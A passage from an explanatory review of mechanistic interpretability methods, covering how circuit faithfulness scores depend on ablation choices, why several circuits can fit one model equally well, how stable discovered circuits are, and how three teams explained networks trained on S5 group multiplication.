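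A score over 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the model does, so it shouldn't count as a success. This may happen because ablation has removed something that was working against that name. An average near 100% can also hide large errors in both directions. For example, a circuit that scores 150% on half the prompts and 50% on the rest averages 100%. Miller and colleagues found this kind of spread, with the middle half of the scores spanning up to 50 percentage points.

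The score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio. If the full model's logit differences on three prompts are 6, 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 5, 3.5 and 1.5, the ratio of the averages is 95%. But the percentages for the individual prompts are 83%, 88% and 300%, which average 157%. A prompt's percentage can become enormous when the full model barely prefers either name, which explains why a few prompts in Miller and colleagues' data scored tens of thousands of per cent.

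*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 26-head circuit scored 0.956 when the replacement values were averages, 0.906 when they were constants tuned to reproduce the model's output, and 0.644 when they came from sentences containing three different names. The paper's measure differs from the original because it also subtracts the model's score with everything ablated.

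Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing the documentation of a piece of code. The paper normally takes replacement values from a changed prompt. When it used averages instead, the circuits for two models got every answer wrong, while a circuit for a third was still right 92% of the time.

### How the replacement value defines the task

We can't say which of these scores is correct without deciding what the circuit is supposed to do. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny transformers whose workings were known because other researchers had built them from written programs. One of these transformers calculates what proportion of the letters so far are x's, and it needs a connection that gives an attention head each token's position in the sequence.

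Token positions are the same for every input of a given length. If a researcher replaces this connection's activation with the one from another input of that length, the head still receives the right positions, so the connection seems unnecessary. If she replaces it with zero, the model fails, and the connection seems essential.

An earlier study defined the correct circuit using zero ablation, then tested three automatic search methods against it. Those methods replaced activations with values from other inputs instead of zeros, and all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using replacements from other inputs and adapted two of the methods to search for edges. All three methods then found the circuit perfectly.

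In the indirect-object task, replacing an activation with its average over similar sentences keeps the information that a name should come next, so it tests only how the model chooses between the names. Zero ablation is the better choice for a researcher who also wants to explain how the model predicts that a name comes next.

The replacement value can also supply a wrong answer. Another circuit that Miller and colleagues tested helps a model recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When they ablated the whole model to averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those activations carried information about the other sport. The researchers who proposed this circuit only wanted to find where the model recalls the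 sport, so the result doesn't contradict them.

### Strict tests and random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests. Three of these ask whether a circuit is close to ideal:

- *Equivalence* requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often, with the circuit ahead on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
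- *Independence* requires that, once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's performance has no statistical relation to the full model's.
- *Minimality* requires every connection to matter. The researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure how much it changes when they remove one of the new connections. A circuit fails if removing one of its original connections has no more effect than this.

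They tested six circuits. Two were in transformers built from written programs, and both passed all three tests. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed the independence and minimality tests, and the circuit for completing code documentation passed only minimality. Both came from small experimental models. The indirect-object circuit passed none of the tests, and neither did the Greater-Than circuit, which GPT-2 uses to predict that a war ended in a later year than it began.

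Equivalence is an odd measure of similarity. A circuit that reached 99% of the model's logit difference on every prompt would fail, because it would score below the model every time, while one that was far too confident on half the prompts and far too hesitant on the other half would pass. So the indirect-object circuit's failure is compatible with a score of 87%. Passing can also be weak evidence, since a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test whenever the test finds no significant defect. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these two tests miss a real defect.

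The failure on minimality is more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's connections, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that every head mattered, because their test let them remove other heads first. A backup head may do almost nothing until the name movers are removed, then contribute a great deal.

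Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with circuits assembled from randomly chosen paths through the model. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model. The other two discovered circuits beat random circuits with 30% as many. Ablating any of the four also did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size from the rest of the model. The discovered circuits were therefore far from random, though none was ideal.

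Random circuits are easy to outperform, however, even when they are large. Suppose a task depends on 20 particular connections. A random selection of 90% of the model's connections will include all 20 only about 12% of the time, and missing one may ruin the circuit's performance. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits outscored all 100 random sets of the same size.

The comparison is also uneven, because researchers searched for the circuit but not for the random circuits it was compared with. If someone generated 1,000 random circuits and kept the best, that circuit would have a 91% chance of beating all 100 in a new random set, purely because it had been selected. The search in *Query Circuits* (2025) similarly finds a circuit for each of several paraphrases of a prompt and keeps the most faithful one. The paper points out that the score must therefore rise with the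 number of paraphrases.

A fairer baseline repeats the whole search on data that contain nothing to find. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) swaps the labels within pairs of examples, reruns the entire selection procedure, and checks whether the original result still stands out. Even then, the paper emphasises that a good result doesn't show that the chosen heads are the only ones that would work.

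### Changed prompts

If GPT-2 discards any name that appears twice, it should make more mistakes when both names do. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length wasn't responsible. This supported their explanation, although they admitted that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

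They had tested only the full model on these prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit too:

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
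| Mary three times, John twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Each further mention of Mary lowered the model's performance on the task but barely lowered the circuit's. If the circuit carried out the procedure attributed to it, it should have failed.

Nainani and colleagues attributed the circuit's success to the way it was tested. The original circuit has no connection from a second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition, because the original prompts never contained one. When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, those heads therefore received information about the second "John" but not the second "Mary". As a result, the circuit suppressed "John" and produced the right answer. The ablation itself led to that answer, much as the exclusion rule centred on 10.5 moved the average towards 10.5.

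The original explanation survived in part. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the changed prompts, they found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections for each additional "Mary". These larger circuits scored just under 0.8.

More recent studies have found differences even among ordinary prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a way to trace a circuit for a single prompt without ablation. In GPT-2, the circuits formed distinct clusters that depended mainly on the order of the names ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"), and heads received different information in different clusters. In another small model, Pythia-160M, the clusters depended on finer details of the wording. Miller and colleagues had already found that the original circuit scored higher with one order of names than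 with the other.

*Query Circuits* found circuits of about 500 connections for differently worded versions of an indirect-object prompt, and 66 connections appeared in all of them. On a different task, subject-verb agreement, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that two groups of templates had circuits in GPT-2 small with almost no connections in common.

So whether the indirect-object circuit holds on new prompts depends on what we count as the circuit. Nainani and colleagues found the same heads, but the connections and the information passing through them vary more. Researchers have begun preparing materials to check this systematically. *Beyond Patching* (2026), for example, provides 15 paraphrases of each indirect-object prompt and five for each of ten other tasks.

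### The model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues found a weakness in averaging scores over ordinary prompts: GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes in this task that they barely affect the average. A one-line program that always gave the right name would match the model's answer on about 99% of prompts, but we would learn nothing from it about how the model works.

They therefore counted agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit agreed with 99.5% of the right answers but only 15.2% of the wrong ones. With replacement values from other sentences, it agreed with 91.2% of the right answers and 40.6% of the wrong ones. The circuit thus reproduced more of the model's mistakes under the test that gave it a lower faithfulness score.

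The model is often nearly undecided when it makes a mistake, so a small difference between the circuit and the model could easily lead them to different answers. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing mistakes with correct answers on which the model had been equally undecided. Every indirect-object circuit they tested still agreed with the model less on the mistakes.

Next they searched for heads that would help the circuit reproduce the mistakes. They added 63 combinations of head and position, then tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts, on which the model made 225 mistakes. The original circuit reproduced 14% of them and the enlarged one 75%, while agreement on the right answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Adding the same amount of randomly chosen material worked less well, and so did shifting the output towards the wrong name. Because they tested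 on new prompts and compared against random additions, the improvement is unlikely to come only from the search.

### Biased choices or a loose claim?

This history shows no sign of dishonesty and little sign that Wang and colleagues chose their test to make the circuit score well. They explained why they used averages and why they took them from sentences with three different names. They rejected zero ablation after seeing its results, so that decision was post hoc, but they disclosed it and gave a reason that would also apply to other circuits.

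Their other choices didn't consistently raise the score either. Using averages and specified token positions raised it. Ablating nodes instead of edges lowered it, and so did averaging before taking the ratio. They also computed the averages from only about seven sentences per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score rises with more sentences.

It would be different if researchers tried several tests and reported only the one that suited them, and readers usually can't tell whether this has happened. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) is unusually open about its choice of test. It tests its circuits with mean ablation and reports that, in early trials, even one condition of a stricter method, causal scrubbing, was much harder to satisfy. Causal scrubbing also replaces activations inside the circuit, using values that should make no difference if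 the explanation is right.

The larger problem with the indirect-object circuit is that the claim is stated loosely. The evidence supports the narrow claim that on these 15 templates, with the MLPs intact and the model already prepared to produce a name, these heads recover on average 87% of the logit difference. None of the later studies refutes that. But readers easily take the claim to mean that GPT-2 identifies indirect objects by discarding repeated names, and the changed prompts and the model's mistakes show that this is at best part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in their abstract that their tests "also point to remaining gaps in our understanding".

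Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, limited their claim to what their scores supported. They studied how a small model handles sentences whose beginnings mislead the reader about their grammar. Their two circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.20 and 3.48, where 1 is ideal. They published both scores and said they could not claim to have described the full mechanism, only its most influential parts.

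Researchers can also report results under several replacement values, a small version of the multiverse analysis described earlier. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with averages instead of zero, because zero is an arbitrary value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses four values to test a method for finding the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. A method scores 1 if it ranks every backup head above every other head, and guessing scores 0.5. Across the four values, ablating one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75. The new method, which looks for heads that become important once others are gone, scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

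## Choosing one circuit when several fit

Two different circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour equally well, in which case the faithfulness score gives no reason to report one rather than the other. This is an example of non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. Researchers who search for circuits still usually write as if each task had exactly one. Wang and colleagues, for example, wrote of trying to "discover the circuit" for indirect objects.

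### Two paths that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small example. A network has one input, X, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals the input, and either node alone would be enough to produce it. To test a circuit, we replace every node outside it with zero:

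| Circuit | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Same as the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 0 | 0 | Only when X = 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | Always |
| B | 0 | 1 | Always |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | Always |

Researchers who find circuit A and researchers who find circuit B can both truthfully report a perfect score. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because A and B are the same size. That preference also rules out A and B combined, which is the only circuit that describes the whole network.

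Further interventions can show which circuit is correct. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B still outputs 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit that contains only A, which leaves the circuit that contains both. Replacing the missing nodes with ones instead of zeros would also have singled out this circuit, because A alone and B alone would each have output 1 whatever the input.

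Trained models contain similar redundancy. GPT-2's backup heads, which take over when researchers ablate the name movers, are one example.

### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

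The team ran each circuit as a separate network and kept those that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network.

A single neuron can have several interpretations because researchers must choose which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. A high cutoff makes the neuron a NOR gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 0, while a low cutoff makes it a NAND gate, which gives 1 unless both inputs are 1. In one network, a cutoff of 0.321 made a neuron NOR and a cutoff of −0.003 made it NAND, and researchers could extend both interpretations consistently through the later layers.

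Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR, one that computes "A or B, but not both" and one that computes "A without B, or B without A". To test whether certain neurons carry out a step of an algorithm, they recorded those neurons' activations on one input and inserted them while the network processed another. If the neurons do carry out that step, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. This test is stricter than faithfulness because it also checks the intermediate steps, but 159 ways of matching the algorithms to neurons passed it perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

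These totals make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit creates another perfect circuit, so some of the 85 may differ only trivially. For another network trained on XOR, the team listed 56 formulas that compute XOR, and the tests ruled out all but four because the rest didn't match the network's neurons. But Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one.

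Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, even though the team skipped the larger circuits to save time. The median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

Networks trained on more tasks may have fewer explanations for each one. When the team trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but with no noticeable further drop beyond four gates. Training the networks to a much lower error had little effect on the number. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

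Networks with random weights occasionally compute a logic gate by chance, and the team found multiple explanations in those too. These networks do compute the gate, so it's reasonable to look for an explanation of how. But nobody trained them, so finding a neat algorithm in a network isn't evidence that the network learned it.

### Larger models

Counting gives a general reason to expect many working circuits in a language model, even though nobody can list them all. Suppose that 40 connections each add something to the logit difference between two answers. These connections have about 1.1 trillion subsets. If every subset's total is between −10 and 10, and we divide that range into a million equal intervals, at least one interval must contain more than a million subsets. The totals of those subsets differ by no more than 0.00002, which is rarely enough to change the answer.

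*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses a similar argument to prove that several circuits with few connections in common can all be faithful to the same task. In a real model the contributions don't simply add up, because each component affects the ones after it. The proof also shows only that such circuits exist, so we need experiments to learn how often researchers would find them.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits with different structures that could replace one another in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons from pretrained language models and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

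Researchers may not notice the alternatives because the usual search procedure returns only one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that the procedure averages each connection's importance over all the prompts. If the model handles half the prompts in one way and half in another, the resulting circuit mixes the two.

Researchers also have to decide how finely to divide the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were similar across examples of the same task, but also across unrelated tasks, largely because they contained the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example.

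### How far the circuit changes with the data

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much a discovered circuit depends on the prompts and settings used to find it. The paper focuses on EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a popular search method. Ablating every connection separately takes too long in a large model, so EAP-IG estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. It averages the gradients at several points between an ordinary prompt and an altered one. It then averages each connection's score over all the prompts and keeps the highest-scoring connections.

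The team tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters each. The tasks were indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index:

$$J=\frac{\text{number of connections in both circuits}}{\text{number of connections in at least one}}$$

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. These are the averages over models and tasks:

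| What the team changed | Overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generated new prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 20 connections each, with an overlap of 0.561, would share about 14 connections. Oddly, resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. This may be because the team resampled by drawing at random from the original set and allowing repeats, so each new set left out about 37% of the original prompts and contained less information.

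Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. The team tried seven combinations of settings on one of the Llama models. For Greater-Than, six of the seven circuits were about equally good, disagreeing with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts. But one of these had 10 connections, another had 28, and they shared only three.

The lowest overlap, 0.071, is less informative because it comes from two indirect-object circuits that were both poor explanations of the model. They had one connection in common out of 14, and each failed to match the model on 69% of prompts.

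Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of GPT-2's connections exactly, without gradients, a typical connection's effect varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. With the faster gradient estimates, the variation was often larger than the average. They point out that unstable circuits don't prove non-identifiability, because too few prompts or a poor approximation could also cause them. They recommend rerunning the search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average is above 0.8.

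### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A researcher with several candidate circuits will usually report the most faithful one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this is a good way to choose. They ran four search methods up to 30 times each on four language-model tasks, including indirect objects and Greater-Than. They then compared circuits of equal size found by the same method. They scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's on 100 prompts, then checked how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, this second check was instead whether the circuit chose a later year.

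They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts. The table gives the proportion of misranked pairs and, in brackets, how many percentage points worse the preferred circuit was in those pairs:

| Search method | Resampled signals | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
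| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Choosing at random would get about half the pairs wrong. With resampled signals, the faithfulness score got far fewer wrong, and the wrongly chosen circuits were only one or two points worse on average. The score and the check used different sets of 100 prompts, so chance alone would reverse the order of some circuits this similar.

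The mistakes were more serious in another experiment, where Geng and colleagues replaced randomly chosen parts of published circuits with parts from elsewhere in the model, keeping the size the same. On the Greater-Than task, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs when it used resampled signals and 53.4% when it used zeros. With zeros, the better-scoring circuit in a misranked pair was on average 25.5 points worse than the other.

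However, the check on new prompts also replaces the signals outside the circuit with resampled ones, so Geng and colleagues were judging zero ablation by a standard based on resampling. Someone who thought zeros were the better test could take the same figures as evidence that resampling selects the wrong circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* also reports that the two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons. The experiment shows that the replacement value can determine which circuit is chosen, but it can't show which value is right. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can give the model's answers without working as the model does.

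They blame the misranking on how ablation changes the signals reaching the circuit. A circuit may score well because it works well with artificial signals, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour poorly. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that the score had misranked on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits and checked whether the better circuit now scored higher. They tried up to 50 random choices of signals per pair and counted a success only if the same choice also corrected the order on new prompts. They succeeded for 96 pairs, and for 60 of these, restoring about 5% of the available groups of signals was enough.

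This is good evidence that the artificial signals contributed to the misranking, but 50 attempts per pair gave the search many chances to succeed. To judge the result of 96 out of 100, we would need to know how often the same search could reverse a correct ranking. As Geng and colleagues point out, the restored signals may also have given a circuit information that it could not have computed itself.

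### Choosing the tidiest explanation

In the historical cases, the dispute was usually over which observations to count. But when several circuits fit the evidence equally well, a researcher can use every prompt, report every score and still choose the explanation she favours.

Méloux and colleagues' 2025 paper lists 24 valid interpretations of a single XOR circuit. One of them is

$$\neg\big(\neg(A\wedge B)\rightarrow\neg(A\vee B)\big)$$

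which simplifies to "A or B, but not both". Another is

$$\neg\big((\neg(A\wedge B)\vee\neg(A\vee B))\rightarrow(\neg(A\wedge B)\rightarrow\neg(A\vee B))\big)$$

Both formulas compute XOR and fit the activations of every neuron in the circuit. Almost anyone would publish the one that simplifies easily, and readers would conclude that the network computes XOR much as a textbook does. Nobody would have dropped any data or done anything dishonest, but they would have chosen that formula because it made a tidier story.

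The same thing could happen with the Greater-Than circuits in Llama. A researcher who could label all 10 connections in one circuit but only half of the 28 in another would probably report the smaller one, and could defend her settings as reasonable.

Preregistration and blind analysis would not prevent this. A researcher could fix her test in advance and run it without knowing which circuit she was testing, and several circuits would still pass. She could reduce the problem by reporting all the circuits that passed, as in a multiverse analysis, or by saying in advance how she would choose between them.

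Researchers have good reason to prefer a simple explanation, because it is easier to understand and often easier to test. But training rewards a network for correct outputs, and a convoluted way of computing them can be just as accurate as a simple one. A researcher who chooses an explanation for its simplicity shouldn't then present that simplicity as a discovery about the network.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

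One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. If it lets people predict and control what a model does, it may not matter that another explanation works equally well. Méloux and colleagues (2025) discuss this view and compare the situation with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

Usefulness can be a harder standard to meet than faithfulness. If an engineer wants to stop the two-path network from ever outputting 1, she might disable circuit A because she has read that it explains the network's behaviour perfectly. The outputs would stay the same, because circuit B still copies the input. Circuit A predicted the outputs correctly but did not help her control them. Two explanations are interchangeable in practice only if they also predict the same results when somebody intervenes,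 and researchers have to test that separately.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a related defence. If circuits found with different prompts can replace one another, they may be samples from one underlying mechanism. On this view, it doesn't matter much which one a researcher finds, as long as she doesn't take their differences as evidence that the model has a separate circuit for each type of prompt.

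The results from small networks may also not apply to large ones. Méloux and colleagues accept this but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. The later work on Pythia and other language models suggests that the problem doesn't disappear completely.

### Requiring a circuit to be stable

Another response is to report only the parts of a circuit that survive changes in the data. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) developed a method that guarantees this kind of stability. They delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability $p$, run an ordinary search method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the search selects it in at least a proportion $\tau$ of the runs, typically 95%. They exclude components that the search almost always rejects, and also leave out those in between,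 which they treat as undecided.

They then prove, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing up to $r$ examples would not change any of the definite decisions, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.6$, which they used for their main image experiments, $r$ is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. To cover five changes with the same $\tau$, they would have to delete nearly 90% of the examples in each run, which is practical only if the dataset is large.

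On GPT-2's indirect-object task, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the model's connections, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. For Greater-Than, the figures were 1% and 4%. Anani and colleagues report that they chose the best values of $p$ and $\tau$ for each language task. This choice may make the method look a little better than it would in ordinary use.

The results for image classifiers are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate, while the full model was only 7% accurate. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that called every picture a crocodile would have scored 100%. A circuit that is so much more accurate than the model also isn't reproducing the model's behaviour on those pictures.

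The guarantee also covers only changes to the examples. It doesn't establish whether another search method or replacement value would give the same circuit, or whether a different circuit would work equally well. In the two-path network, if the search method chose A over B on every dataset, A would be certified. If it chose A in half the runs and B in the other half, neither would reach 95%, and the certified circuit would be empty.

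## Networks trained on group multiplication: three successive explanations

A search that keeps finding the same circuit can still lead to the wrong explanation. Other researchers can check for this by explaining the same kind of network independently. In 2023 and 2024, three teams did this with small networks trained to multiply the elements of a group, and each explained the networks differently. The task is simple enough for researchers to list every possible input with its correct answer.

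### The task

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The rule must be associative, so that brackets don't matter. The six ways of rearranging three cards in a row form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. If the cards are A, B, C, swapping the first and third gives C, B, A, and then swapping the first two gives B, C, A. The same swaps in the opposite order give C, A, B, so the order matters.

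The teams worked mainly with S₅, the group of all 120 permutations (rearrangements) of five objects. The network receives two permutations, $x$ and $y$, and has to identify their product $xy$, the single permutation with the same effect as applying both in turn. It trains on some of the 14,400 possible pairs (40% in the two later studies), memorises those, and only much later gets the rest right.

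It has one hidden layer, in most of these experiments with 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on $x$ to one that depends on $y$. It outputs the sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Each possible answer $z$ then gets a logit:

$$\text{logit}(z)=w(z)+\sum_i u_i(z)\,\text{ReLU}\big[l_i(x)+r_i(y)\big]$$

The teams wanted to know how such simple sums can multiply permutations.

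### The first explanation: multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. For example, this matrix swaps the first two of three cards:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A\\B\\C\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}B\\A\\C\end{pmatrix}$$

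The sum of its diagonal, called the trace, is the number of cards that stay in place. The trace is 3 for the identity and at most 1 for the other five permutations.

On this account, the network looks up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ and multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$. It then scores each answer $z$ by the trace of $\rho(xy)\rho(z)^{-1}$. If $z$ is the right answer, this matrix is the identity, which gives the largest possible trace.

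Mathematicians can break representations down into irreducible ones, which they cannot divide further. Chughtai and colleagues found two of these in their main S₅ network. The sign representation is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The standard representation consists of 4 × 4 matrices. The evidence came from four places:

| Where they looked | What they found |
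|---|---|
| Logits | The traces of the two representations explained 84.8% of the variation |
| Input and output weights | The two representations explained almost all the variation in the input weights and 94% in the output weights |
| Neurons | They could recover the matrices $\rho(xy)$ from the neurons' outputs almost exactly |
| Ablations | Removing the standard $\rho(xy)$ from the neurons raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55 |

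The loss is low when the network gives the right answers high probability. Guessing evenly among 120 answers gives a loss of 4.79, so the ablated network did worse than guessing. Removing $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ from the same neurons did not raise the loss, as the explanation predicted. Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns in networks of two types trained on seven groups, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm.

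The multiplication was the least certain step. In the neurons associated with the standard representation, $\rho(xy)$ explained only 11.3% of the variation, and another 12.1% fitted none of the expected terms. Chughtai and colleagues discounted this residual as probably a side effect of multiplying with ReLU, after checking that removing it did not affect performance.

### The rival explanation: cosets

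In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment to build on it but came to a different conclusion, and their explanation does not need matrices.

The permutations that leave the first card in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the whole one. Those that move the first card to the second place form a coset of that subgroup, and those that move it to the third place form another. Suppose a neuron has to detect whether the product of two permutations moves the first card to the third place. The earlier permutation moves that card somewhere, and the later one moves the card from some place to the third. The product does what we are looking for only if those two places are the same. The neuron can check this by giving each place a number and using the opposite number for the later permutation:

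| Earlier permutation moves the first card to | Later one fills the third place from place 1 (−2) | From place 2 (0) | From place 3 (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1 (+2) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Place 2 (0) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Place 3 (−2) | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is 0 exactly when the places match. ReLU also turns negative sums into 0, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. If either neuron is active, the product can't move the first card to the third place, and the output weights lower the score of every answer that does. With five cards there are 25 combinations of card and place, enough to identify any permutation.

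Stander and colleagues discovered this when they noticed that one neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values. They then compared every neuron in 128 S₅ networks with all 156 subgroups of S₅ and kept the best match for each neuron. Choosing the best of 156 can make a random neuron look slightly more orderly than it is. But for the vast majority of neurons, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total, which is far too small for the search to explain.

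### Which evidence fitted both accounts

Stander and colleagues confirmed that the weights were concentrated on a few irreducible representations and that the logits followed the traces. Their ablations, which differed somewhat from the earlier ones, also showed that the neurons with these patterns were essential. However, they argued that coset neurons would produce all of these results too.

Suppose the network scores an answer $z$ by counting how many of the 25 cosets contain both $z$ and the true product. That count is the number of objects that the two permutations put in the same place, and the trace in the standard representation is that number minus 1. The logits would therefore follow the trace whether the network multiplied matrices or counted matches.

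The other lines of evidence were also less independent than they looked, so they add less support than their number suggests. The logits are weighted sums of the neurons' outputs, so if they follow the trace of $\rho(xy)\rho(z)^{-1}$, a researcher should be able to recover something close to $\rho(xy)$ from the neurons, however the network produced it, and removing it should ruin the logits.

Stander and colleagues could not find the lookup tables or the matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They also found a pattern in the neurons' output weights that the matrix account did not predict. The correlation between these weights averaged 0.81 for neurons tied to the same coset, but about zero for neurons tied only to related subgroups, which often share a representation.

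### Interventions that could not separate the accounts

To test the coset account more directly, Stander and colleagues altered the networks in ways that should either break the mechanism or leave it intact. For example, reversing the sign of both numbers that a neuron adds should not hurt performance, because a sum of 0 stays 0, but reversing only one should ruin it. Every result matched their prediction. They emphasized the effect of replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes negative sums positive instead of setting them to 0. This reduced the loss from about two millionths to less than one trillionth, which they called "a very strange property" that the matrix account did not predict.

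The third team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from the whole group and the identity alone, so the networks could not have been using cosets. These were the average accuracies:

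| Change to the network | S₅ (Stander and colleagues) | Addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two sets of input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
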